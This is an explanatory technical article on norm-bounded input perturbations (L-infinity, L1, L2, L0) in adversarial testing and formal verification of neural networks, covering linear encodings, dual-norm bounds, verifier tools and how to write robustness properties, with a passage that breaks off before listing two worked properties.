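# L-infinity and L1 norm-bounded perturbations in testing and verifying neural networks for images, malware, collision avoidance and driving

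## What a norm-bounded perturbation is and what a test or a proof shows

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to a neural network's input whose size, measured by a mathematical function called a norm, stays within a stated limit. The input may be the pixels of a photograph, the features of a phone app, the distance and heading of a nearby aircraft, or a frame from a car's camera. Engineers use such perturbations to check whether a trained network's output stays acceptable under every change within that limit. Testers search the allowed changes for one that makes the network err, while verification programs try to prove that no such change exists.

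### Networks, scores and margins

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In most of the networks that researchers have verified, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Because a ReLU has two straight pieces, a trained ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means that the space of inputs splits into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

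A classifier is a network that computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The output is wrong when the margin is zero or negative.

Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B, of which A is correct. The score of A is ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) and the score of B is ReLU(x1 - x2), so the margin is

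m = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) - ReLU(x1 - x2).

At the point (1, 1), A scores 1 and B scores 0, so m = 1. If x2 falls to 0.4 and x1 stays the same, A drops to 0.4 and B rises to 0.6. The margin is then -0.2, and the network gives the wrong answer. Networks in use are far larger. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) reports that even a small network for reading handwritten digits has over 60,000 parameters. Nobody can find the errors in a network of that size by inspecting its formula.

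### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose an input has four values, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1), which might be four grey pixels on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the input changes to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1), the perturbation is the difference, (0.3, 0, -0.4, 0). Researchers measure its size in four ways.

| Measure | Rule | Computation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Largest absolute change to any single value | max(0.3, 0, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 |
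| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 + 0 | 0.7 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| L0 | Number of values that changed | count of 0.3 and -0.4 | 2 |

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a general formula that raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root. Setting p to 1 gives L1, and 2 gives L2, the ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum and the result approaches L-infinity. L0 counts the changed values and is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change doesn't alter the count.

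An L-infinity limit lets every pixel change, but none by more than the limit, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains. An L0 limit caps the number of pixels that change, but not how much each one changes. An L1 limit caps the total change, which can be concentrated in one value or spread over many. For two inputs, the changes within a given limit form a square for L-infinity, a diamond for L1 and a circle for L2, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness. L-infinity and L1 are common in verification because they lead to linear constraints, according to Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.

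### The perturbation set and local robustness

To set up a test, an engineer chooses an input, a norm and a radius, usually written ε. The radius is the largest perturbation size allowed, in the units of the input. The perturbation set is all valid inputs within that radius of the chosen input.

The set includes only valid images, so every pixel value must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For the four pixels above, with the L-infinity norm and a radius of 0.2, the 0.2 pixel may take any value from 0 to 0.4 and the 0.5 pixel any value from 0.3 to 0.7. The limits on valid values shorten the other two ranges, to 0.7 to 1 for the 0.9 pixel and 0 to 0.3 for the 0.1 pixel.

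A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every member of the perturbation set. For the L-infinity version, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) require in *Reluplex* that the network assign x the same label as every x' whose L-infinity distance from x is at most the radius. If the network labels x correctly, robustness means that it labels every member of the set correctly, which holds exactly when the smallest margin in the set is positive.

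Proving a statement about every member of a perturbation set is much harder than establishing one about many members. Suppose a digit image has 784 pixels, and each can stay the same or move one grey level up or down. The perturbation set then contains 3^784 images, a 375-digit number, so checking them one at a time is infeasible. If the inputs are real numbers, the set is infinite.

The definition also depends on a judgement that cannot be calculated. Huang and colleagues assume that a human would put every point in the chosen region in the same class, and they leave the choice of region to the user. If the radius is so large that some image in the region actually looks like an 8 instead of a 3, a network that classifies that image as an 8 is correct but still violates the formal property.

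### Three possible outcomes

A *counterexample* is an input in the perturbation set for which the network's output violates the required condition. In the two-input network, (1, 0.4) is a counterexample for the point (1, 1) at any radius of 0.6 or more under the L-infinity, L1 or L2 norm, because only one value has changed. A counterexample may come from a verifier or from an attack, which searches for counterexamples without attempting a proof. Anyone with the network can run the input and see the wrong answer.

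A *proof* shows that the set contains no counterexample. Many verifiers prove this by computing a lower bound on the smallest margin in the set. If that bound is positive, so is every margin.

Verification can end without a decision. Suppose the smallest margin in the set is 0.3, the verifier can only guarantee that it is at least -0.1, and the lowest margin an attack has found is 0.4. No counterexample exists, but the verifier hasn't proved this because its lower bound is negative. The two results show only that the smallest margin lies between -0.1 and 0.4. The attack's failure doesn't prove that there is no counterexample, because the attack evaluated only some members of the set. A verifier that runs out of time also leaves the question undecided.

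A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every property, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "undecided" to everything would be sound. Completeness is harder because, as Katz and colleagues proved, deciding such properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential running times in the worst case. Many verifiers therefore give up completeness for speed, and an undecided result from one of them is no evidence against the network.

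Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this annual competition for these tools awarded 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gave nothing for an undecided result or a timeout, and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that claimed a counterexample, because they could check its input by running it through the network.

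Rounding can affect even that check. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. When the margin is close to zero, rounding can change its sign. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules required the input to lie exactly in the permitted set. A counterexample whose output missed the required condition by up to 0.0001 still earned its points, but the organisers did not use it to mark a rival's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that results in borderline cases can still depend on how a machine executes the network.

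### From one input to an accuracy figure

Published results usually summarise many such tests. In an invented example with one norm and one radius throughout, a network correctly classifies 95 of 100 unperturbed test images. An attack finds counterexamples for 25 of the 95, so the network's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under the attacks tried, is 70%. A sound verifier then proves local robustness for 55 of the remaining 70, so the certified accuracy, the share of test inputs classified correctly and proved locally robust, is 55%.

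The remaining fifteen images have neither a counterexample nor a proof. The true share of robust images therefore lies between 55%, if the network is robust at none of the fifteen, and 70%, if it is robust at all of them. Certified accuracy is the lower bound and robust accuracy the upper bound. Li and colleagues describe attack as over-estimating and verification as under-estimating the same quantity. If a complete verifier with a longer time limit then proves nine of the fifteen robust and finds counterexamples for the other six, both figures become 64%, although the network has not changed.

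Comparing a robust accuracy from one paper with a certified accuracy from another therefore cannot show which of two networks is more robust. A low certified accuracy is especially easy to misread. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for some small networks trained to resist attacks, while most incomplete verifiers cannot do so for networks trained that way. A reader who saw only the incomplete verifier's figure would think such a network fragile.

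Even with better tools, each proof covers only one input and one set of perturbations around it. Certifying 64 images gives no guarantee for another image, and a proof for small pixel changes may not hold when the camera tilts. A radius that is safe for one input may also be unsafe for another. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs of a single aircraft network and found counterexamples close to some but none within twice that distance of others. They also defined a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of the network over all pairs of nearby inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

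### Where the practice came from

By 2004, spammers were defeating simple learned filters by adding innocuous words. The current work on fooling neural networks starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest L2 change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. An exact search was too hard, so they approximated it. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a misclassified near-copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with first observing the phenomenon empirically.

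Their comparison with random noise shows why testers search for perturbations instead of sampling them at random, which would have missed the errors. On two small digit networks, random noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Perturbations found by search, with average sizes of only 0.058 and 0.065, made the same networks wrong on every image.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a reason why small perturbations can change a network's output, and moved the discussion to the L-infinity norm. If every input to a weighted sum shifts by epsilon, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by epsilon times w times n, where n is the number of inputs and w is the average magnitude of their weights. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is still epsilon, however many inputs there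 are, so with thousands of inputs, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the score. They argued that networks built from ReLUs and similar units behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

Formal checking of neural networks was then at an early stage. Katz and colleagues reported that existing dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Huang and colleagues reduced the region around an image to a finite grid and searched it exhaustively. In 2017 Katz and colleagues extended a standard method for solving linear constraints to handle ReLUs directly, and proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) instead added a linear approximation of the whole network to the solver's problem, and reported that the method was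 still fragile and prone to timeouts on difficult properties.

A year later, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, used one tool, Neurify, to analyze networks for handwritten digits, Android malware, aircraft collision avoidance and car steering. They used norms to define the permitted changes for the digit networks and for some of the steering work. For malware and aircraft, they instead used custom properties from earlier studies, including ten of the fifteen aircraft properties, which came from Katz and colleagues.

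## Choosing the norm: why tools support L-infinity and L1

A norm's ball is the set of all points within a given radius of the chosen input, as measured by that norm. With two input variables, the L-infinity ball is a square and the L1 ball is a diamond, and both still have flat sides when there are more variables. Many verifiers pass part of their work to a linear solver, a program that minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. Such a solver can represent a flat-sided set exactly, which is the main reason verifiers favour these two norms.

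Such a set is called a polytope. Liu and colleagues define it as the intersection of halfspaces, each the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality. To give a ball to a linear solver, an engineer therefore has to write it as a list of linear inequalities, preferably a short one.

### Writing the two balls as linear constraints

Call the chosen input c, with values c_1 to c_d, and the perturbed input x. The L-infinity ball of radius ε needs two inequalities per input:

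c_i - ε ≤ x_i ≤ c_i + ε, for i = 1, ..., d.

That makes 2d inequalities, each involving a single input. For a radius of 0.3 around the point (1, 1), x1 and x2 must both lie between 0.7 and 1.3.

The L1 ball takes more work, because its definition contains absolute values:

|x_1 - c_1| + ... + |x_d - c_d| ≤ ε.

An absolute value isn't linear, because it has a kink at zero, but an L1 bound can be written as a set of linear inequalities, one for every combination of plus and minus signs. Two inputs need four inequalities, such as (x1 - c_1) - (x2 - c_2) ≤ ε. Together these describe the diamond exactly, because the sum of the absolute values equals the largest of the signed sums. However, d inputs need 2^d inequalities, and for a digit image with 784 pixels that is a 237-digit number.

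The standard remedy is to add one helper variable t_i for each input and require

-t_i ≤ x_i - c_i ≤ t_i, for i = 1, ..., d,

t_1 + ... + t_d ≤ ε.

Each t_i is at least as large as the change to input i. If the t_i add up to no more than ε, so do the changes, and x lies in the ball. Conversely, for any x in the ball, setting each t_i to |x_i - c_i| satisfies every inequality. The new list therefore allows the same inputs as the original definition. It has d extra variables and 2d + 1 inequalities, or 1,569 inequalities for the digit image.

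For the earlier two-input network, the counterexample (1, 0.4) satisfies the L1 constraints for radius 0.6 around (1, 1), with t_1 = 0 and t_2 = 0.6. The point (0.6, 0.6) is in the L-infinity ball of the same radius but violates the L1 constraints, because t_1 and t_2 would each have to be at least 0.4 and their sum would exceed 0.6.

The limits on valid values are linear too, so the perturbation set remains a polytope when the engineer adds them to either list.

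Helper variables also explain an apparent disagreement about L1. Liu and colleagues state that L1 leads to linear constraints, while Wang and colleagues, describing their verifier Neurify, call their L1 and L2 constraints "no longer linear" and propose solvers that support quadratic constraints for both. Their L1 formula is not linear as written because it contains absolute values. Once helper variables replace these, a linear solver is enough for L1, and only L2 needs a quadratic one.

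L-infinity suits Neurify for another reason, which helper variables don't remove. Before calling a solver, Neurify computes bounds from an interval for each input. An L-infinity ball consists of exactly such intervals. An L1 ball limits the total change across all inputs, so a large change to one leaves less for the others, and separate intervals cannot represent that. The same difficulty arises with ensembles of decision stumps and trees. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, explain that all earlier work on these models considered only L-infinity, because each node of a decision tree tests one feature. For other norms, a verifier has to account for how changes to different features depend on one another.

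### Sides and corners

The long and short lists for the L1 ball reflect its geometry. A polytope's flat sides are called facets, and its corners are called vertices. The L1 ball has as many facets as the L-infinity ball has vertices, and vice versa.

| Number of inputs | L-infinity facets | L-infinity vertices | L1 facets | L1 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
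| 784 | 1,568 | 2^784 | 2^784 | 1,568 |
| d | 2d | 2^d | 2^d | 2d |

With three inputs, the L-infinity ball is a cube and the L1 ball is an octahedron. Without helper variables, an exact linear description needs one inequality per facet. With d inputs, that means 2d inequalities for the L-infinity ball but 2^d for the L1 ball, which is impractical when d is large. The helper variables avoid this problem because a polytope's projection can have far more facets than the polytope itself. They describe a polytope in 2d dimensions that has few facets and whose projection onto the original d dimensions is the L1 ball.

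The L1 ball has few vertices, which makes it easy to minimize a linear function over the ball. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum at some vertex, and each vertex of the L1 ball changes one input by the full ε, up or down. For the ball around a digit image, a program could find the minimum by evaluating the function at 1,568 points.

This shortcut doesn't work for a whole network, because the network's margin is only piecewise linear. Suppose a network with one input has the margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) - 0.1, and x can range from -1 to 1. The margin is 0.9 at both ends and -0.1 at x = 0, so checking only the ends would miss the error.

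### Where linear constraints stop working

The L2 ball of radius ε around an input c is the set of points x where (x_1 - c_1)^2 + ... + (x_d - c_d)^2 ≤ ε^2. With two or more input dimensions, its boundary is curved, so no finite set of linear inequalities describes it exactly. A verifier can enclose it in a box, the L-infinity ball of the same radius, and any proof for the box also holds for the L2 ball inside it. But the corners of the box lie ε√d from the centre, which is 28ε for a 28×28 digit image, so a network may fail near a corner and still be correct throughout the L2 ball.

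Solvers for quadratic constraints avoid that loss, so L2 is usable, though less convenient than L1. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) wrote verification as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their networks had weights of -1, 0 or 1 and hidden units with only two possible outputs. The program is linear for L1 and L-infinity. For L2, the single constraint on the input makes it quadratic, but the network's own constraints stay the same. The quadratic constraint is convex, meaning that the set it describes contains the straight line between any two of its points, and solvers exist for such problems. Neurify used one of them, Gurobi, for L2 properties and a linear solver, lp_solve, for the linear constraints that arose during its search.

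L0 raises a different problem because its perturbation set isn't convex. Suppose the limit is one pixel. If one image changes only the first pixel and another changes only the second, the image halfway between them changes both and exceeds the limit. Linear constraints alone can describe only convex sets, so a verifier has to consider the possible choices of pixels, and there are 80,007,984 ways to choose three pixels out of 784.

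An engineer can encode that choice by giving each input a switch, a variable z_i that must be 0 or 1. For pixels between 0 and 1, the constraints are |x_i - c_i| ≤ z_i and z_1 + ... + z_d ≤ k, so a pixel can change only if its switch is 1, and at most k pixels can change. The solver then has to search over the switch settings, which can take exponential time.

If the switches may instead take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints become linear once helper variables replace the absolute values. The constraints then describe the L1 ball of radius k, cut off at the valid pixel range. A proof for that L1 ball therefore covers every change to at most k pixels, however large each pixel's change is. An L1 counterexample may not be an L0 counterexample, since it may change more than k pixels.

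### The lowest value of a linear function

The norms also help verifiers that compute bounds instead of calling a solver. These verifiers construct a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the ball. For the common norms, a short formula then gives the function's minimum over the ball.

Let the function be w·x = w_1 x_1 + ... + w_d x_d, and let δ = x - c be the perturbation. Then w·x = w·c + w·δ. Since w·c is fixed, minimizing w·x means minimizing w·δ.

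In an L-infinity ball, each δ_i can take any value from -ε to ε regardless of the others. The lowest choice is -ε where the weight is positive and ε where it is negative, so input i contributes -ε|w_i|. Adding the contributions gives

minimum over the L-infinity ball = w·c - ε(|w_1| + ... + |w_d|).

In an L1 ball the absolute changes add up to at most ε. A change of size |δ_i| lowers the function by at most |w_i||δ_i|, which is at most the largest absolute weight times |δ_i|. Over all inputs, the function can therefore fall by no more than ε times the largest absolute weight. Spending the whole budget on the input with that weight achieves exactly this fall, so

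minimum over the L1 ball = w·c - ε max(|w_1|, ..., |w_d|).

The worst case over an L-infinity ball thus depends on the L1 norm of the weights, and the worst case over an L1 ball depends on their L-infinity norm. These two norms are duals of each other, while the L2 norm is its own dual. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at least minus the product of the L2 norms of w and δ, and it reaches that value when δ points in the opposite direction to w.

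In the two-input network, the first ReLU receives x1 + x2 - 1, which equals 1 at the point (1, 1). With radius 0.3, its lowest input is 1 - 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 over the L-infinity ball, 1 - 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 over the L1 ball, and 1 - 0.3 × √2, or about 0.58, over the L2 ball. The gap between the norms widens with the number of inputs. For 784 equal weights, an L-infinity perturbation can lower the sum 784 times as far as an L1 perturbation of the same radius. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument relies on this arithmetic.

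Valid ranges complicate these formulas slightly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for any box that uses the lower limit of each input whose weight is positive and the upper limit of each input whose weight is negative. It remains exact when the valid range has shortened some of the intervals.

When inputs are restricted to a range, the exact minimum of a linear function over an L1 ball comes from changing the input with the largest absolute weight until it reaches its limit, then moving to the next, until the total change equals the radius. Consider 3x1 - x2 at the point (0.2, 0.5), with an L1 radius of 0.5 and values restricted to 0 to 1. The dual-norm formula allows a fall of 1.5. But x1 can drop by only 0.2, which lowers the function by 0.6. Raising x2 by the remaining 0.3 lowers the function by another 0.3,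 so the total fall is 0.9. The formula is still safe because it covers a larger set, but its bound is looser than necessary.

Attack programs also use the dual norms to find the direction in which a score falls fastest. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.perturbation_models*, part of a library for attacking machine-learning models, pairs L1 with L-infinity and L2 with itself, and lists no dual for L0. The minimum when at most k inputs can change (an L0 limit) is still easy to find by calculating how far each input alone could lower the function within its valid range and adding up the k largest amounts.

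The dual-norm formula is therefore no reason to prefer L1 to L2. A verifier that relies on linear constraints handles L-infinity and L1 exactly but needs additional techniques for L2. A verifier that computes bounds can handle all three norms by changing little more than the formula, if its other steps don't require a box-shaped input region.

### What current tools accept

That proviso matters in practice, as the documentation of the alpha-beta-CROWN family shows. The *API Usage* page of auto_LiRPA, the family's library for computing bounds, lists one perturbation class for all Lp norms with p of at least 1, which include L1, L2 and L-infinity, and another for L0. The library uses the norm in a step named "concretize", which turns a linear function of the input into a number. In the library's *Examples*, the introductory robustness check uses L-infinity, a training script has an L0 option,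 and a script that perturbs the network's weights instead of its input uses L2. CROWN, an older program in the family, let users choose L1, L2 or L-infinity on the command line, according to the usage notes that Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

The complete verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, is more restrictive. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe it as a verifier "that only supports box input domains". When its first bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box into smaller boxes, which is easy to do. To check a condition that applies only inside some other region, they enclose the region in a box and use the verifier to prove that every point in the box either lies outside the region or satisfies the condition.

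They apply this to control systems, but the same rewriting should work for an L1 ball. The condition would be that either |x_1 - c_1| + ... + |x_d - c_d| is greater than ε or the margin is positive. Li, Zhong and colleagues list absolute values and sums among the supported operations. The drawback is a much larger search region, since the L1 ball fills half of its surrounding box with two inputs, 1/120 with five, and less than one part in three million with ten. The method may be practical for a controller with a few inputs, but it looks unpromising for images.

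Commercial software built on the verifier also uses a box: MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, defines robustness for its verification function by a lower and an upper limit on each input. *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents the settings for the alpha-beta-CROWN interface introduced in MATLAB R2026a, lists options for the bounding method and the attack but none for the norm. Its example lets every pixel of 20 digit images change by up to 0.01. The program proves four images robust, finds counterexamples for 13 and leaves three undecided. A user who wants an L1 result would have to use another tool or accept a proof over the box surrounding the L1 ball.

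PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, also accepts intervals. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), the simplest way to define a property is to give an interval for each input and a condition on the outputs. PyRAT also reads VNN-LIB, a standard file format for properties. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it uses several kinds of zonotope to calculate which outputs a network can produce. Liu and colleagues define a zonotope as a cube that has been linearly transformed and shifted.

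Zonotopes suit L-infinity because the L-infinity ball is a box, which is a zonotope. The L1 ball for two inputs is also a zonotope, since it is a rotated square. With three or more inputs, the L1 ball is not a zonotope, because every face of a zonotope looks the same after a half-turn about its centre, and the triangular faces of an octahedron (the three-input L1 ball) do not. A zonotope method must therefore enclose the L1 ball in a larger zonotope or add constraints to that zonotope.

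Star sets have no such restriction. Liu and colleagues define them by allowing any convex polytope in place of the cube, so the L1 encoding with helper variables fits without loss. Their survey includes NNV, which computes reachable outputs layer by layer, and Marabou, which, like Reluplex, combines search with optimisation. Both approaches can in principle handle an L1 ball exactly, the first through star sets and the second through extra linear constraints. A given release may not have a ready-made L1 option, in which case the user would have to write the encoding by hand.

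Researchers who study binarized networks also test fewer norms than their encodings permit. Kim and Luedtke cite four studies that turn verification into a logic problem and one that uses star sets, all for L-infinity. The two L1 studies they cite instead measure how many perturbed inputs the network misclassifies. Kim and Luedtke chose integer programming partly because it adapts easily to L1, L2 or L-infinity, and they concentrated on L1.

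### What each norm models

A norm that tools handle easily may still be wrong for a given test. L-infinity suits inputs in which every value may be slightly off, such as sensor readings accurate to within a known tolerance or images with a little noise in every pixel. L1 suits inputs in which a few values may change a lot, such as images with a handful of corrupted pixels. When features can only be 0 or 1, as in many malware detectors, the L1 size of a perturbation is the number of features that change.

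At the radii people would normally choose, L-infinity and L1 bounds each allow perturbations that the other excludes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 lets every value shift by eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Shifting them all by that amount gives an L1 size of 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. An L1 radius of 12 excludes that change, since spread evenly it allows only 1/256 per value, about one step. But it does allow 12 values, the equivalent of four whole pixels, to change from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times the L-infinity radius.

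Using one larger ball to cover both cases makes the robustness property too strict. An L-infinity ball that includes every change with an L1 size of up to 12 needs a radius of 1, which allows any image to become any other, so no useful classifier can satisfy the property. An L1 ball that includes every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 needs a radius of about 96, enough to alter 96 values completely, which makes the property far stricter than the original L-infinity one.

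In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, Hein and Croce found that models proven robust for one norm had no guarantee for others. They proposed a training method that enforces robustness for L1 and L-infinity together, and reported the first models proven robust for every Lp norm with p ≥ 1.

For a linear margin, the dual norms explain why the L1 and L-infinity norms can cover L2 as well. Suppose the margin stays positive for L1 changes up to 12 and for L-infinity changes up to 8/255. The margin at the centre must then exceed both 12 times the largest absolute weight and 8/255 times the sum of the absolute weights. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so the margin also stays positive for L2 changes up to √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61. By comparison, the largest L2 ball inside the L1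 ball has a radius of only 0.22, and the largest inside the L-infinity ball has a radius of 0.03.

The argument depends on the margin being linear. A ReLU network could be correct throughout the L1 and L-infinity balls and still fail at a point of the L2 ball outside them, so proofs for those two balls don't by themselves prove correctness at the larger L2 radius.

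## Writing down the property to be checked

To check a network, an engineer has to state the reference input, the norm, the radius and its units, the range of valid inputs and the condition on the output. Errors in any of these are hard to notice, because a verifier given the wrong radius still returns a correct proof of a different property from the one the engineer intended.

The reference input and its true label usually come from a test set, but some definitions use the network's own answer in place of the label. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines the correct class as the one the network outputs at the reference input. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, this definition requires it to keep answering 8, and a proof shows only that the mistake is stable. With the true label, the property fails even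 at radius zero, because the network misclassifies the reference input.

### The radius and its units

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most programs divide these values by 255. Many then normalise them by subtracting the colour channel's average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't change the difference between two images, but both divisions do, so a radius has to be divided by the same numbers as the pixels.

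The table shows a change of eight steps in each of the three forms, for a channel with a mean of 0.491 and a standard deviation of 0.247.

| Form of the pixel | Valid range | Radius for eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| As stored | 0 to 255 | 8 |
| Divided by 255 | 0 to 1 | 8/255, or about 0.031 |
| Normalised | -1.99 to 2.06 | about 0.127 |

A common mistake is to apply the bound of 8/255 to the normalised values. Each pixel value can then change by only 0.031 × 0.247, or about 0.008 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is two of the 255 steps instead of eight. The proofs are valid, but they cover changes a quarter of the intended size, so the network looks more robust than it is. The opposite mistake, applying the normalised bound of 0.127 to values between 0 and 1, allows changes of about 32 steps and makes the network look fragile.

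Each channel of a colour image has its own standard deviation. With values of 0.247, 0.243 and 0.262, a radius of 8/255 becomes 0.127, 0.129 and 0.120 after normalisation. The L-infinity ball becomes a box with slightly unequal sides, which a single radius can't describe. For L1, the engineer has to multiply each normalised change by its channel's standard deviation before adding up the changes.

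Normalisation is simpler to handle as the first layer of the network. This layer only multiplies and adds, so it introduces no ReLUs, and the property can then use pixel values from 0 to 1 and a single radius. Inputs with different physical units, such as the distances and angles in an aircraft network, need the same care with scaling.

### Where the radius comes from

Sometimes the sensor determines the radius. If a distance sensor is accurate to within 0.5 metres, an L-infinity radius of 0.5 metres on that input covers every reading it could give for one true distance. If the concern is an attacker, the radius can represent how much the attacker can change, such as the number of features a malware author could alter without breaking the program.

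The usual argument for bounding changes to photographs is that a change people can't see shouldn't alter the label. This doesn't give a precise bound, because visibility depends on the image. A viewer may notice a change of eight steps in pixel value, about 3% of the range, in a clear sky but not in gravel.

Image researchers often take the radius from earlier papers. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021), a paper about L1 attacks, uses an L1 radius of 12 to match previous work by Maini and colleagues, and describes 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity as "standard". Reusing a radius lets readers compare networks, but it gives no reason to believe that the radius fits a particular camera or threat. Anyone who plans to deploy the network has to justify the radius separately. Testing several radii helps because it shows how much the result depends on the choice.

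### Removing invalid inputs

The perturbation set contains only valid inputs, so the engineer has to intersect the ball with the valid range. For an L-infinity ball around c and values between 0 and 1, Abad Rocamora and colleagues write the result as

max(0, c_i - ε) ≤ x_i ≤ min(1, c_i + ε), for i = 1, ..., d.

Restricting the L-infinity ball to valid pixel values still gives a box. At a radius of 8/255, the restriction shortens the interval only for pixel values fewer than eight steps from 0 or 255.

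Restricting inputs to the valid range changes the L1 ball much more. Each corner of the ball changes a single value by the entire radius, but a value between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1 and stay in that range. At a radius of 12, every corner is therefore outside the valid range. Croce and Hein point out that the ball's intersection with the valid range differs most from the original ball for L1, because L1 radii are much larger than the usual L2 and L-infinity radii.

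Croce and Hein also worked out how many values the worst perturbation for a linear function changes when the valid range limits each change. For pixels drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, they proved that it changes at least (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2 values on average, where ⌊3ε⌋ is 3ε rounded down. For a radius ε of 12, that is 18.5 values. They calculated numerically that the average is above 2ε, which is 24 values at this radius. The figures for a particular photograph will differ because pixels in real images are not uniformly random.

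Earlier L1 attacks applied the two limits in sequence, moving a candidate image to the nearest point of the L1 ball and then clipping each value to the valid range. Suppose the original values are (0.9, 0.5), the radius is 0.5, and the candidate is (1.5, 0.8). The nearest point of the ball is (1.3, 0.6), which clipping turns into (1, 0.6), a perturbation of L1 size 0.2. But (1, 0.8) is also valid, has size 0.4, and is closer to the candidate. The attack therefore leaves more of the allowed perturbation unused than it needs to, and Croce and Hein show that such attacks cannot reach some parts of the perturbation set. Their own attack finds the nearest point of the intersection of the ball and the valid range directly, with essentially the same amount of computation. Using it, they found that earlier studies had overestimated the L1 robustness of their networks.

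A verifier that ignores the valid range of pixel values still gives sound proofs, but its counterexamples may be invalid images, with pixels brighter than white.

### The required output

For a classifier, the margin must stay positive. Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide this into one problem per competing class, which is to find the smallest difference between the correct class's score and the competing class's score. With ten digits, there are nine such problems.

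A regression network outputs a quantity, such as a distance, so small changes in its output may be harmless. The condition is then that the output y stays within a tolerance τ of a target y0:

y0 - τ ≤ y ≤ y0 + τ.

The target can be the true value or the network's output at the reference input. Suppose the true distance is 10 metres, the network outputs 12, and the tolerance is 3. The perturbed output may rise to 15 if the target is the network's output, but only to 13 if the target is the true value, because the network's existing error uses up two of the three metres.

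Some conditions have fixed limits and no reference input. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give the example of a network for adaptive cruise control, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. For speeds from 0 to 50, relative speeds from -50 to 50 and distances from 0 to 150, their formula requires the acceleration to stay between -3 and 1, but the sentence explaining the formula gives the range as -1 to 3. A verifier can't detect this kind of mistake, because either range makes a valid property.

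Advisory systems recommend an action, and several actions may be acceptable. Suppose a network scores five manoeuvres, of which the first two are safe. The property to check is that one of those two has the highest score. A counterexample is an input for which one of the other three scores at least as high as both. A test that required the first manoeuvre would report an error whenever the network switched to the second, even though that is also safe. In the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified, the lowest score determines the advice, so the inequalities are reversed.

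### Two properties of the worked network

The two-input network from the first section can now have a full specification. Its reference input is (1, 1), where the correct class is A. Both inputs may be any real number, so there is no valid range to apply. The output condition is that the margin

m = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) - ReLU(x1 - x2)

stays positive. There are two properties to check:

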